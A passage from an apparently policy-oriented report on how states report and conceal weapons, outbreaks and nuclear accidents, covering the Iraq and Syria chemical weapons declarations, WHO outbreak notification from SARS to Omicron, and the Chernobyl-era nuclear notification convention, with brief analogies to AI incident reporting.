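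UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. In February 2003 its head, Hans Blix, warned the Security Council not to conclude that items existed just because Iraq could not account for them, though he did not rule out that they existed. The United States and Britain invaded the next month. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992.

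Some of the gaps did reflect a lie about work done before the 1991 war. A former member of the program told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had used about 550 kg of growth medium it had declared "lost" to make undeclared anthrax. Inspectors were therefore right to doubt the accounts, but it was a mistake to infer a current stockpile from a false statement about the past. The group also saw signs that Iraq hoped to resume biological work one day, which was a reason to continue monitoring but did not show that Iraq had a weapon.

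How much a gap in a state's weapons accounts proves depends on how often innocent states have gaps too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50% chance that a state has hidden weapons, and that 95% of states with hidden weapons have gaps in their accounts. If only 10% of innocent states have gaps, finding one raises that chance to about 90%. If 80% of innocent states have gaps, it rises only to 54%. Iraq was closer to the second case. It had destroyed weapons in secret and been through a war and an uprising, so its accounts would not have balanced even if it had told the truth in 2002.

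Iraq's last declaration, in December 2002, ran to about 12,000 pages. Iraq gave an incomplete account of its old weapons programs but correctly stated that it no longer had the weapons. The US government treated the declaration as another lie. A state gains nothing by reporting truthfully if others will punish it whatever it reports.

### The chemical weapons declaration and inspection system

UNSCOM was a temporary body imposed on a defeated state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a milder system to 193 member states that joined by choice. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them and its plans for destroying both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to count the weapons, seal them and watch their destruction. Members also declare each year what their industries do with certain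 chemicals that have weapons uses, and inspectors visit some of the factories.

Inspectors who visit declared sites can establish whether a declaration is accurate, but they are much less likely to find out whether it is complete. The Convention provides for challenge inspections to address this. Any member can demand that inspectors go to a suspicious site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, even against Syria.

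Most members' declarations have caused far less trouble than Syria's. Nearly all members have filed a first declaration, a much higher share than submit the yearly biological forms. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of them in July 2023. Some omissions were innocent. Albania discovered a forgotten store of mustard agent in 2002, eight years after ratifying the Convention, and declared it within months. Libya's case is closer to Syria's. It declared a stockpile in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found and declared hundreds of mustard shells that his government had left out.

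Lateness has been more common than deceit. The United States submitted its first industrial declaration in 2000, about three years late, because it could not require companies to provide the information until Congress passed a law. Governments that want to declare what AI companies are doing could face the same delay. In 2007 the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council asked members that expected to be late to explain the difficulty and say whether they wanted help. The OPCW also trains national officials and gives them software for preparing declarations. It thus treats a late declaration as an administrative problem, at least at first, and suspects deceit only when there is other evidence of it.

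### Syria's first declaration and its amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. A joint OPCW-UN mission worked in the country from October 2013 to September 2014, during the civil war (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). The mission helped ship declared chemicals out of Syria, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

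The coercion of 2013 led to the removal of a large arsenal within about a year. Syria's declaration was surprisingly large, but it was incomplete. From 2014 an OPCW team compared Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews, and kept finding discrepancies. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and its additions included a plant for producing the poison ricin. The amendments made the declaration more complete, but a long series of amendments can come from a state correcting honest mistakes or from one conceding only what inspectors have already discovered.

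Chemical weapons attacks continued. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Chemical traces linked the sarin to the precursor in Syria's original stockpile, so Syria had either kept some of the precursor or made more. The OPCW also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on a city in 2018 (Global Issues, *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons*, 2021). Syria and its ally Russia denied that the government was responsible.

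These investigations gave the OPCW evidence of recent use that did not have to be inferred from a gap, which the Americans lacked in Iraq in 2003. But they could not show where the remaining weapons were. The Syrian government controlled access and stalled. According to al-bab (2021), the OPCW proposed talks for May 2021, and Syria replied in August, suggesting October. Syria then refused a visa to a team member who had been coming for seven years. By late 2020 there had been 86 monthly reports and more than 20 meetings, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), but many questions remained open.

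In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 member states suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organization. The penalty was weak for a government already under heavy sanctions and fighting for survival, and it had no visible effect on Syria's declarations.

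### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. Unlike Assad's government, it wanted inspectors to find things. Inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus in March and April 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Syria had assisted 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

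The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, indicates how much the old declarations may have omitted. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought at least four could require a declaration. That share can't be applied to the rest, since inspectors probably went first to the places they suspected most. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent.

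In May 2026, a team searching undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs matched the types used in the 2017 attacks, and the rockets matched those used in Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The find came 17 months after the change of government and more than 12 years after the first declaration.

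Russia had said for years that the OPCW was keeping the Syrian file open for political reasons. In September 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the issues could have been resolved much earlier if the OPCW had acted in good faith. Documents could not settle this dispute, but the weapons are strong evidence against Russia's view, because Assad's government could have declared them at any time. They do not resolve every gap. In May the OPCW still counted 19 of its 26 outstanding issues as open, and some may turn out, as in Iraq, to come from lost records or weapons that no longer exist.

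Some difficulties remain despite Syria's cooperation. Syria told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff from the country in March 2026 and suspended work there until security improved. Syria blames Israeli attacks for halting some visits. A cooperative government can still lose material before inspectors reach it, and its own report may be the only way anyone learns of the loss.

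Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript. In August inspectors found that the inventories matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs contained no chemical agent, but this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

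Members had already rewarded the change by making it easier for Syria to regain its voting rights. Their 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure that the council had demanded first, and as of May 2026 it had formally completed none. But in November 2025 they let the council consider progress instead, and the council restored the rights in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. Waiting for a complete declaration would have punished the new government for its predecessor's secrets. The drawback is that Syria got its rights back while inspectors still could not call its declaration complete.

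On 23 November 2026 a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). That week the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). But as of May 2026, inspectors had not visited most of the suspected locations. They had reached about 20 in the 14 months since March 2025, and at that pace 100 would take nearly six years.

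## Outbreak notification under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations (IHR) require governments to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks. WHO relies on them to do so and cannot send inspectors into a country against its will, as the United Nations could in Iraq. But an outbreak is harder to hide than a store of weapons. Patients see doctors, relatives post messages online and travelers carry the disease abroad, so WHO often hears about an outbreak before the government reports it.

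### SARS and the old rules

Before 2007, governments had to notify WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Many did not report even these, because they feared losing trade. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

The rules did not require China to report SARS, because it was a new disease, but news of it got out during the 87 days before China's report. In late November 2002, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system that scans news articles, picked up stories about a flu outbreak in southern China. WHO asked Beijing about it twice in December, and Beijing replied that it was ordinary influenza. On 10 February 2003, a question about the outbreak appeared on ProMED-mail, a non-governmental service that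 publishes outbreak news without official clearance. According to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013), the world first learned of SARS from this post, a day before the official announcement.

China's first report was also far from complete. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting*, Laxminarayan and Malani note that China did not let WHO teams visit Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began, until early April. Chinese scientists already had evidence that a new coronavirus caused the disease, but WHO's scientists could not confirm this themselves until mid-April. A retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals had many more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count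 from 37 cases to 339.

Laxminarayan and Malani argue that an earlier report could have saved "many hundreds" of lives. SARS killed 916 people by Tsai and colleagues' count, so they are assuming that an earlier report would have prevented much of the epidemic. That is plausible, because isolating patients eventually stopped it.

WHO's members were already trying to revise the old rules before 2003, and SARS made the effort more urgent, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*. They adopted the present regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007.

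### When a state must notify WHO

The regulations bind 196 states. Each has an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a possible threat, they work through a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. A state must always notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other serious diseases such as cholera and Ebola, and for any other event that might concern other countries, officials answer four questions:

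- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. An unidentified disease can therefore qualify, which closes the main gap in the old rules. Under the fourth question, the risk of trade restrictions counts as a reason to report, even though fear of those restrictions is often a government's strongest motive for keeping quiet.

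WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives a state 24 hours from its "assessment of public health information" to notify WHO. A limit that ran from the first illness would be impossible to meet, because at that point nobody knows there is an outbreak. If it ran from the first rumor, states would have to send WHO many false alarms, any of which could hurt their trade. A state could still delay notification by assessing slowly, but the regulations partly prevent this. Tsai and colleagues note that national officials are expected to assess an urgent event within 48 hours, which makes 72 hours in all. But that period starts only when the national government learns of the event. If city officials conceal an outbreak for three weeks and the national government notifies WHO three days after learning of it, the national government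 has met the deadline. Lawmakers who set time limits for reporting AI incidents also have to decide when the time starts to run.

After the first notification, the state must keep sending WHO "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

### Unofficial reports and WHO's power to demand a reply

The 2005 revision also allowed WHO to act on reports from other sources, such as news articles, doctors and ProMED. WHO must first ask the government concerned about such a report, and the government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has. The regulations define this "verification" as the state's own confirmation of what is happening, and they don't require anyone outside the state to check the answer.

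WHO then offers to help the state assess the risk. If the state refuses and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. States must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about infected travelers or goods that suggest an outbreak in another country. In return for candor, the reporting state gets some privacy. WHO tells other states in confidence what they need to know to protect themselves, and generally does not circulate the notification more widely until the disease has spread internationally or another condition is met.

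WHO cannot enter a country uninvited, and the regulations provide no penalty for breaking them. Two states can take a dispute to arbitration only if both have agreed to it. A government that conceals an outbreak therefore mainly risks embarrassment and the distrust of other governments.

The procedure worked quickly in Mexico in 2009, at the start of the H1N1 influenza pandemic. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the dates, partly from the notes of two co-authors who were officials in Mexico at the time. On 10 April, GPHIN alerted WHO to respiratory illness in the village of La Gloria. WHO's regional office for the Americas asked Mexico about it on 11 April, and Mexico replied with a detailed report on 12 April, a Sunday. The United States and Canada had the information the next day.

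Mexico replied 47 days after the earliest case that investigators later confirmed. The reply was prompt and apparently honest, but Mexico did not yet know what the illness was. When WHO asked whether it resembled SARS, Mexican officials said laboratory tests had found no link to a SARS-like virus or to influenza. Mexico's laboratories had found influenza samples that they could not classify, but the chemicals needed to detect the new strain did not exist yet. American and Canadian laboratories identified it in Mexican samples on 23 April, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the world could have responded about a week earlier at best, which would not have stopped the virus from reaching other countries.

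The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified the new virus in a Californian child on 14 April and in a second on 17 April. The United States notified WHO on 21 April according to Zhang and colleagues, but on 18 April according to the CDC's own chronology. Notification therefore took between one and seven days, depending on which case and which notification date one uses.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

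The next new coronavirus tested almost every part of the regulations. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | The first known patients in Wuhan fall ill |
| 27 December | A hospital doctor reports a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to local health officials |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an internal notice, which leaks online, and ProMED asks its readers for information |
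| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases, seven of them severe, and says it has no clear evidence of spread between people |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information under the verification rule |
| 3 January | China replies and reports 44 cases |
| 11 January | A Chinese scientist's team publishes the virus's genome through a colleague in Australia |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
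| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

By 30 December the answers to the first two questions in Annex 2 were arguably both yes, because several patients were severely ill and doctors could not identify the cause. A notification would then have been due by 31 December. China also took about two days to send its reply of 3 January, although the regulations allow one.

Accounts differ on whether China notified WHO at all. China says that Wuhan made the outbreak public on 31 December and that it informed WHO regularly from 3 January. In its first published timeline, in April 2020, WHO said that Wuhan's health commission had reported the cases. In a fuller version in June, WHO made clear that its office in China had found the commission's statement online. The regulations require the national focal point to send a message to WHO, so publishing a statement on a city's website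 is not enough.

Sources also disagree about who in China caused the delay. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) says that local reporting delays held back the global response by several weeks. Wuhan's police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues online. But the city's mayor said on state television that he could release information only with authorization from higher authorities. On 3 January the national health commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings about the disease without permission. The Associated Press later reported that a government laboratory had decoded the genome by 2 January, nine days before other countries could read it and start designing tests. The local and national governments therefore probably both contributed to the delay.

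A shortage of laboratories does not explain much of this. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* records that China enlarged its influenza surveillance network from 63 laboratories and 197 monitoring hospitals in 2005 to 441 laboratories and 556 hospitals in 2009. But some apparent concealment was ignorance. Wuhan reported no new cases for days at a time in mid-January, although China's disease control agency later counted 757 people who had fallen ill by 10 January. Officials could not have confirmed most of those cases then, because hospitals had almost no tests for the virus.

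Small delays matter when cases grow quickly. If cases double every five days, for example, they multiply by 2.6 during a one-week delay and by 18 during a three-week delay. However, many governments did little in February 2020, after WHO had declared an emergency, so they might not have acted on an earlier warning either.

China's reports also remained incomplete. In June 2025, a WHO expert group studying the origin of the virus said that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the work in Wuhan's laboratories. The regulations require states to keep sending information after their first report, but WHO cannot enforce this.

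### How long reports take

The most detailed figures on timeliness come from studies that compare the dates of many outbreaks. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) covers every outbreak that WHO listed in its Disease Outbreak News from 1996 to 2009. According to NEJM Clinician, the sample included 398 confirmed outbreaks, of which 281 had a definable start date. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru et al., 2016) adds five years of data. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens et al., 2020) uses WHO's own records of 296 outbreaks in Africa from 2017 to 2019. Tsai and colleagues compared 322 WHO announcements about avian and H1N1 influenza with ProMED's reports of the same events.

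| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Start of outbreak to discovery | 23 days (median) |
| Chan and colleagues | Start of outbreak to first public communication | 32 days (median) |
| Kluberg and colleagues | Start of outbreak to discovery | 20 days (median) |
| Kluberg and colleagues | Start of outbreak to first public communication | 32 days (median) |
| Impouma and colleagues | First case to the day national authorities heard | 8 days (median) |
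| Impouma and colleagues | The day national authorities heard to the notification to WHO | 3 days (median) |
| Tsai and colleagues | ProMED's report to WHO's announcement | 4.09 days (mean) |

Only the three-day figure from Africa measures how long governments took to tell WHO what they knew. The time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery measures how well a health system finds disease, not whether a government conceals it, since a government can't conceal an outbreak it hasn't found. The time to public communication includes both the delay in detecting the outbreak and any later delay caused by reluctance to disclose it. It also ends when anyone tells the public, whether a newspaper or a ministry.

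Outbreak detection has become faster. MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* quotes a member of Chan's team as saying that the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. By 2009 it was 13.5 days, and the time to public communication was 19 days. Over the whole period, discovery became 7.3% faster each year and communication 6.2% faster.

The longer series, from 1996 to 2014, is less encouraging about disclosure. Kluberg and colleagues found that discovery became 5.5% faster each year but public communication only 2.5% faster. Discovery was significantly faster after the new regulations came into force in June 2007, but communication was not. Even the gain in discovery may have had little to do with the regulations, because the contrast was sharpest when they split the data at 2005, two years earlier. Very long delays did become rarer,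 with the number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public falling from an average of 2.4 a year to 0.75.

Kluberg and colleagues also sorted the outbreaks by how democratic the country was. They saw no clear trend in either measure, but subtracting one median from the other does show a pattern:

| Countries | Days to discovery | Days to public communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
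| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks soonest, but their public then waited longest to hear. Governments that suppress bad news would produce this pattern. However, the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the typical delay, and the groups had different mixes of disease. The researchers could also count the first medical visit as the "discovery", even though the doctor may have seen only one sick patient and not suspected an outbreak. In countries where early patients went straight to hospital, discovery would look fast and the rest of the delay would look like secrecy.

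In Africa, the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to 4 between 2017 and 2019, while the median time from detection to notification rose from 1 day to 4. Governments may have become more reluctant to report, or they may have heard of outbreaks at an earlier, less certain stage and needed longer to confirm them. Over the whole period, the median time from detection to notification was three days, but a quarter of notifications took nine days or more. For hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola and Lassa the median was only one day, so the most frightening diseases did not produce the longest delays, though they are also hard to mistake or hide.

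Tsai and colleagues found that ProMED's average lead over WHO in reporting outbreaks shrank from 17.89 days in 2003 to 2.91 in 2009, and they credit the 2005 regulations. But the lead had already fallen to 4.3 days by 2004, before WHO's members adopted the regulations. The lead is also a poor measure of official secrecy. ProMED was 6.33 days ahead in free countries and 3.17 days ahead in countries that were not free, probably because a free press reports outbreaks before officials have confirmed them. If a government hides an outbreak and also silences the press, the lead could be zero.

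A more basic limitation of all these studies is that they include only outbreaks that somebody eventually reported. Six of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, including Eritrea and Gabon, had no outbreaks in Impouma and colleagues' data for the three years. The data can't show whether these countries had no outbreaks, failed to detect them or concealed them.

### Why governments delay

A committee that WHO set up to review how the regulations worked during the Covid-19 pandemic reported in 2021 that countries were still slow to notify WHO of outbreaks. It thought the rules were mostly sound and that the larger problem was states' failure to follow them.

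Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease*, the study of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, offers the best evidence that countries report late partly because they fear the consequences. According to a summary in Talwar and colleagues' 2024 study plan, countries that were especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers reported later, even after allowing for differences in their ability to detect disease. So did countries where the government faced stronger political opposition at home. The second finding suggests that foreign governments can remove only some of the reasons for delay, because a government may also fear its own voters. Any such study depends on how well it measures a country's ability to detect outbreaks, since delays caused by a poor health system could otherwise be mistaken for unwillingness to report.

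Reluctance to report often begins well below the national government. Think Global Health's *Pandemic prevention begins home* cites hospital managers in Brazil who reportedly suppressed doctors' reports of outbreaks on their wards, and Dutch farmers who hesitated to report animal diseases for fear of blame. Local officials may worry that an outbreak will disrupt an important national event and damage their careers. In the 2026 study, Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists in 19 Asia-Pacific countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them. Half said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier, but respondents also raised economic and reputational worries. The respondents were volunteers, and only 14 of the 27 training programs and networks the researchers contacted distributed the survey, so the percentages are not reliable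 estimates for the region.

### What happened to southern Africa after Omicron

In November 2021 southern African countries warned the world unusually quickly about a heavily mutated variant of the Covid-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, 15 days after a laboratory had collected the first sample known to contain it. Scientists in Botswana had also found the variant, which WHO named Omicron on 26 November.

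On 25 November, a day after the report, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. The United States barred most travelers from eight countries in the region from 29 November, and dozens of other governments took similar steps. WHO advised against blanket travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

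The bans were also poorly targeted. Dutch officials soon found Omicron in samples collected in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The Netherlands faced no comparable restrictions, while several countries on the American list had not yet detected a case. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States on 31 December, by which time Omicron was spreading fast in both countries.

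Governments had reason to act quickly, because nobody knew in late November how dangerous the variant was, and even a ban that let some cases through might have given them a few days to prepare. The regulations allow temporary restrictions if a government can justify them on health grounds and they are no stricter than necessary. But *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* had already doubted whether states would obey that limit any better than they had obeyed a similar one in the old rules. WHO does not penalize countries for reporting late or for overreacting to a report, though both break the regulations.

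In the reporting-choice model's terms, South Africa's penalty for reporting came within a day, and every other government could see it. Some of its neighbors faced the same restrictions even though they had reported nothing, so silence did not protect them. But a country with more control over its scientists, or with no neighbor likely to report first, might conclude from this episode that it should wait to report.

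### Remedies: outside sources, laboratories and money

WHO's use of unofficial reports may be the most effective remedy for underreporting so far, because it makes unreported outbreaks more likely to be discovered. Mexico in 2009 and China in 2020 both answered requests that WHO made after learning of an outbreak from other sources. The method works less well where the state controls the press and punishes doctors for talking.

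Outside sources also need steady funding. Canada's GPHIN had spotted early signs of both SARS and the Mexican outbreak, but it stopped sending international alerts in 2019 after managers changed its priorities, and so issued none about Wuhan. In 2023 many of ProMED's moderators stopped work over unpaid wages.

Better laboratories and more trained staff help governments that want to report but can't. In Talwar and colleagues' 2026 survey, 71% of respondents said that training in what to report, and how, would have a high impact, and 71% said the same of better resources for surveillance. Better laboratories are less certain to make a reluctant government more candid. When a country has good laboratories, its trading partners can trust its reports and so react to them faster. They are also more reassured when it reports nothing, and less likely to restrict trade on suspicion alone. Better laboratories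 can therefore strengthen a government's incentive to stay silent.

Many countries now use the "7-1-7" target to find out where delays occur. They aim to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authorities within one day, and begin the main response measures within another seven. Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda checked 41 past events against the target and found that they had met the detection limit in 54%, the notification limit in 71%, the response limit in 49% and all three in only 27%. Because the target separates detection from notification, a government can see whether it needs more laboratories or faster decisions. But the one-day limit covers reports to the country's own health authorities, so a government could meet all three limits without telling WHO.

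Money could offset what a country loses by reporting. The meningitis research by Laxminarayan and colleagues suggests that rewards can work, but financial schemes have a weaker record. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to insure poor countries against pandemics. For Ebola, the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country, so the insurance paid nothing for an outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, between 2018 and 2020. It paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only after the disease had spread around the world. Under terms like these, a country receives money only once its outbreak has spread, which is too late for an early warning. A payment for prompt notification would create a better incentive, though donors would have to pay for some false alarms. The payment would also have to be large to matter, because one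 cholera outbreak cost Peru hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The 2024 amendments and the United States

WHO's members agreed on amendments in June 2024, after the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the 2005 text. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025 and changed the reporting rules only slightly. States still have 24 hours to report, counted from their own assessment of the event. A state that is unsure whether an event qualifies "should" now consult WHO, where the old text said "may". The same change in wording applies to WHO warning other governments when a state refuses its help and the risk justifies a warning. Neither change gives WHO a way to compel a state to report.

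The amendments do more to improve what a state can expect in return for reporting. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", direct WHO to help countries get vaccines, medicines and tests during international emergencies, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. If South Africa could count on early access to vaccines after a report like the one on Omicron, that might offset some of the harm from lost travel. But the amendments do not guarantee any particular amount of money or medicine to a country that reports promptly, and it is too early to judge how much they will help.

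New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations* reports that 11 of the 196 states rejected the 2024 amendments, so earlier versions of the rules still apply to them. WHO's *International Health Regulations* says that the amended text applies to 182 states, which leaves 14 outside it. The difference probably comes from states where the amendments take effect later. Four states had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines, so the 2024 amendments could not take effect for them before September 2026.

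The United States is among the states that rejected the changes (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy institute for developing countries, says these states mainly wanted to protect their sovereignty over health policy, and calls the rejections misguided. By itself, the rejection changes little about American reporting, because the older text contains the same 24-hour duty.

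The United States also left WHO on 22 January 2026. It is less clear whether it still has to notify WHO of outbreaks, because the regulations let states outside WHO take part if they formally accept the rules, but the United States joined as a member and has since left. American scientists and officials can still share information directly with other governments, as they did with Mexico and Canada in 2009. However, Samantaroy (2026), in *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*, reports that in September 2026 the United States was proposing to end its funding for the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. That office had sent Mexico the request for information in 2009.

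## Nuclear accidents and ozone-depleting gases: reports that outsiders can measure

WHO usually hears of a hidden outbreak from people such as doctors, journalists or ProMED's readers. A government can silence many of them, but it cannot stop radioactive dust or a long-lived gas from drifting across its border. Scientists abroad can collect both, estimate where they came from and compare the results with governments' reports. In the reporting-choice model, this raises d, the chance of discovery, so states should be more willing to report. Yet the Soviet Union took almost three days to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident, and Russia still denies that it was the source of a radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 2017. Governments have a much better record of reporting on gases that damage the ozone layer, but air measurements are only one of several possible reasons.

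### Chernobyl, 26 to 28 April 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine started a test on reactor No. 4, which exploded 56 seconds later, according to 10 News' *Chernobyl* (2016). The explosion blew off the reactor's 1,000-ton lid and released radiation straight into the air.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | The test begins, and the reactor explodes within a minute |
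| 27 April, afternoon | The authorities evacuate Pripyat, a neighboring city of 40,000 people |
| 28 April, morning | A radiation alarm goes off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden |
| 28 April, about 3:30 p.m. | Swedish experts rule out Forsmark as the source |
| 28 April, evening | The Soviet news agency Tass announces an accident |
| 29 April | US officials see satellite photographs of the damage |
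| 14 May | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, speaks about the accident in public for the first time |

According to Bowdoin College, radioactive dust on the shoes of a worker arriving for a shift set off the alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl. RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* reports that the Swedes first suspected their own plant and evacuated about 600 workers. WISE International's *Accident and immediate consequences* quotes a participant who recalled that managers at Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear company, thought the radiation came from one of their laboratories. Staff at Forsmark checked inside the chimney and took most of a working day to conclude that the fallout had come from somewhere to the east.

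Diplomats then pressed Moscow for an explanation. Tass issued its statement that evening, about 67 hours after the explosion. The government had known enough to evacuate a city more than a day earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. The Soviet Union might have said nothing if the wind had blown another way. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the southern Urals, and the fallout landed inside the country. The government didn't admit that accident until 1989.

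The statement was also very incomplete. The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline* calls it "terse" and notes that it left the damage unspecified. Soviet officials said the situation was under control, though the fire burned until 10 May. Gorbachev told the nation that residents had left "within hours", but the evacuation had started about a day and a half after the explosion. Soviet scientists gave a fuller account in August, when they spent days answering questions at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna. They mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 the agency's advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Swedish instruments could measure the fallout in Sweden, but foreigners depended on the Soviet Union to learn what had happened inside the plant.

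### The notification convention and its gaps

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organizations. That is well below the 196 states that the health regulations bind.

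The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, nuclear waste, transport and radioactive sources, including those that power spacecraft. Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must notify others only if all of the following are true:

- An accident has released radioactive material, or probably will.
- The material has crossed a border, or may do so.
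- It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state where the accident happened makes these judgments first, usually before anyone else has measurements. The convention sets no radiation level for "significance", whereas the health regulations list diseases for which a single case requires notification. It also sets no deadline in hours, requiring only that notice be given "forthwith". An accident that contaminates only the state's own territory falls outside the duty to notify, so the convention probably would not have required a report on Mayak in 1957.

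Accidents with nuclear weapons fall under a separate article, which lets states notify others but doesn't oblige them to. The five nuclear powers of the time said they would do so voluntarily. The IAEA passes on notifications and can ask for information, but it has no right under this convention to inspect the site, and the text sets no penalty for failing to notify. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless one of them has opted out. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists a reservation opting out by Uzbekistan, which joined in 2025.

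### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

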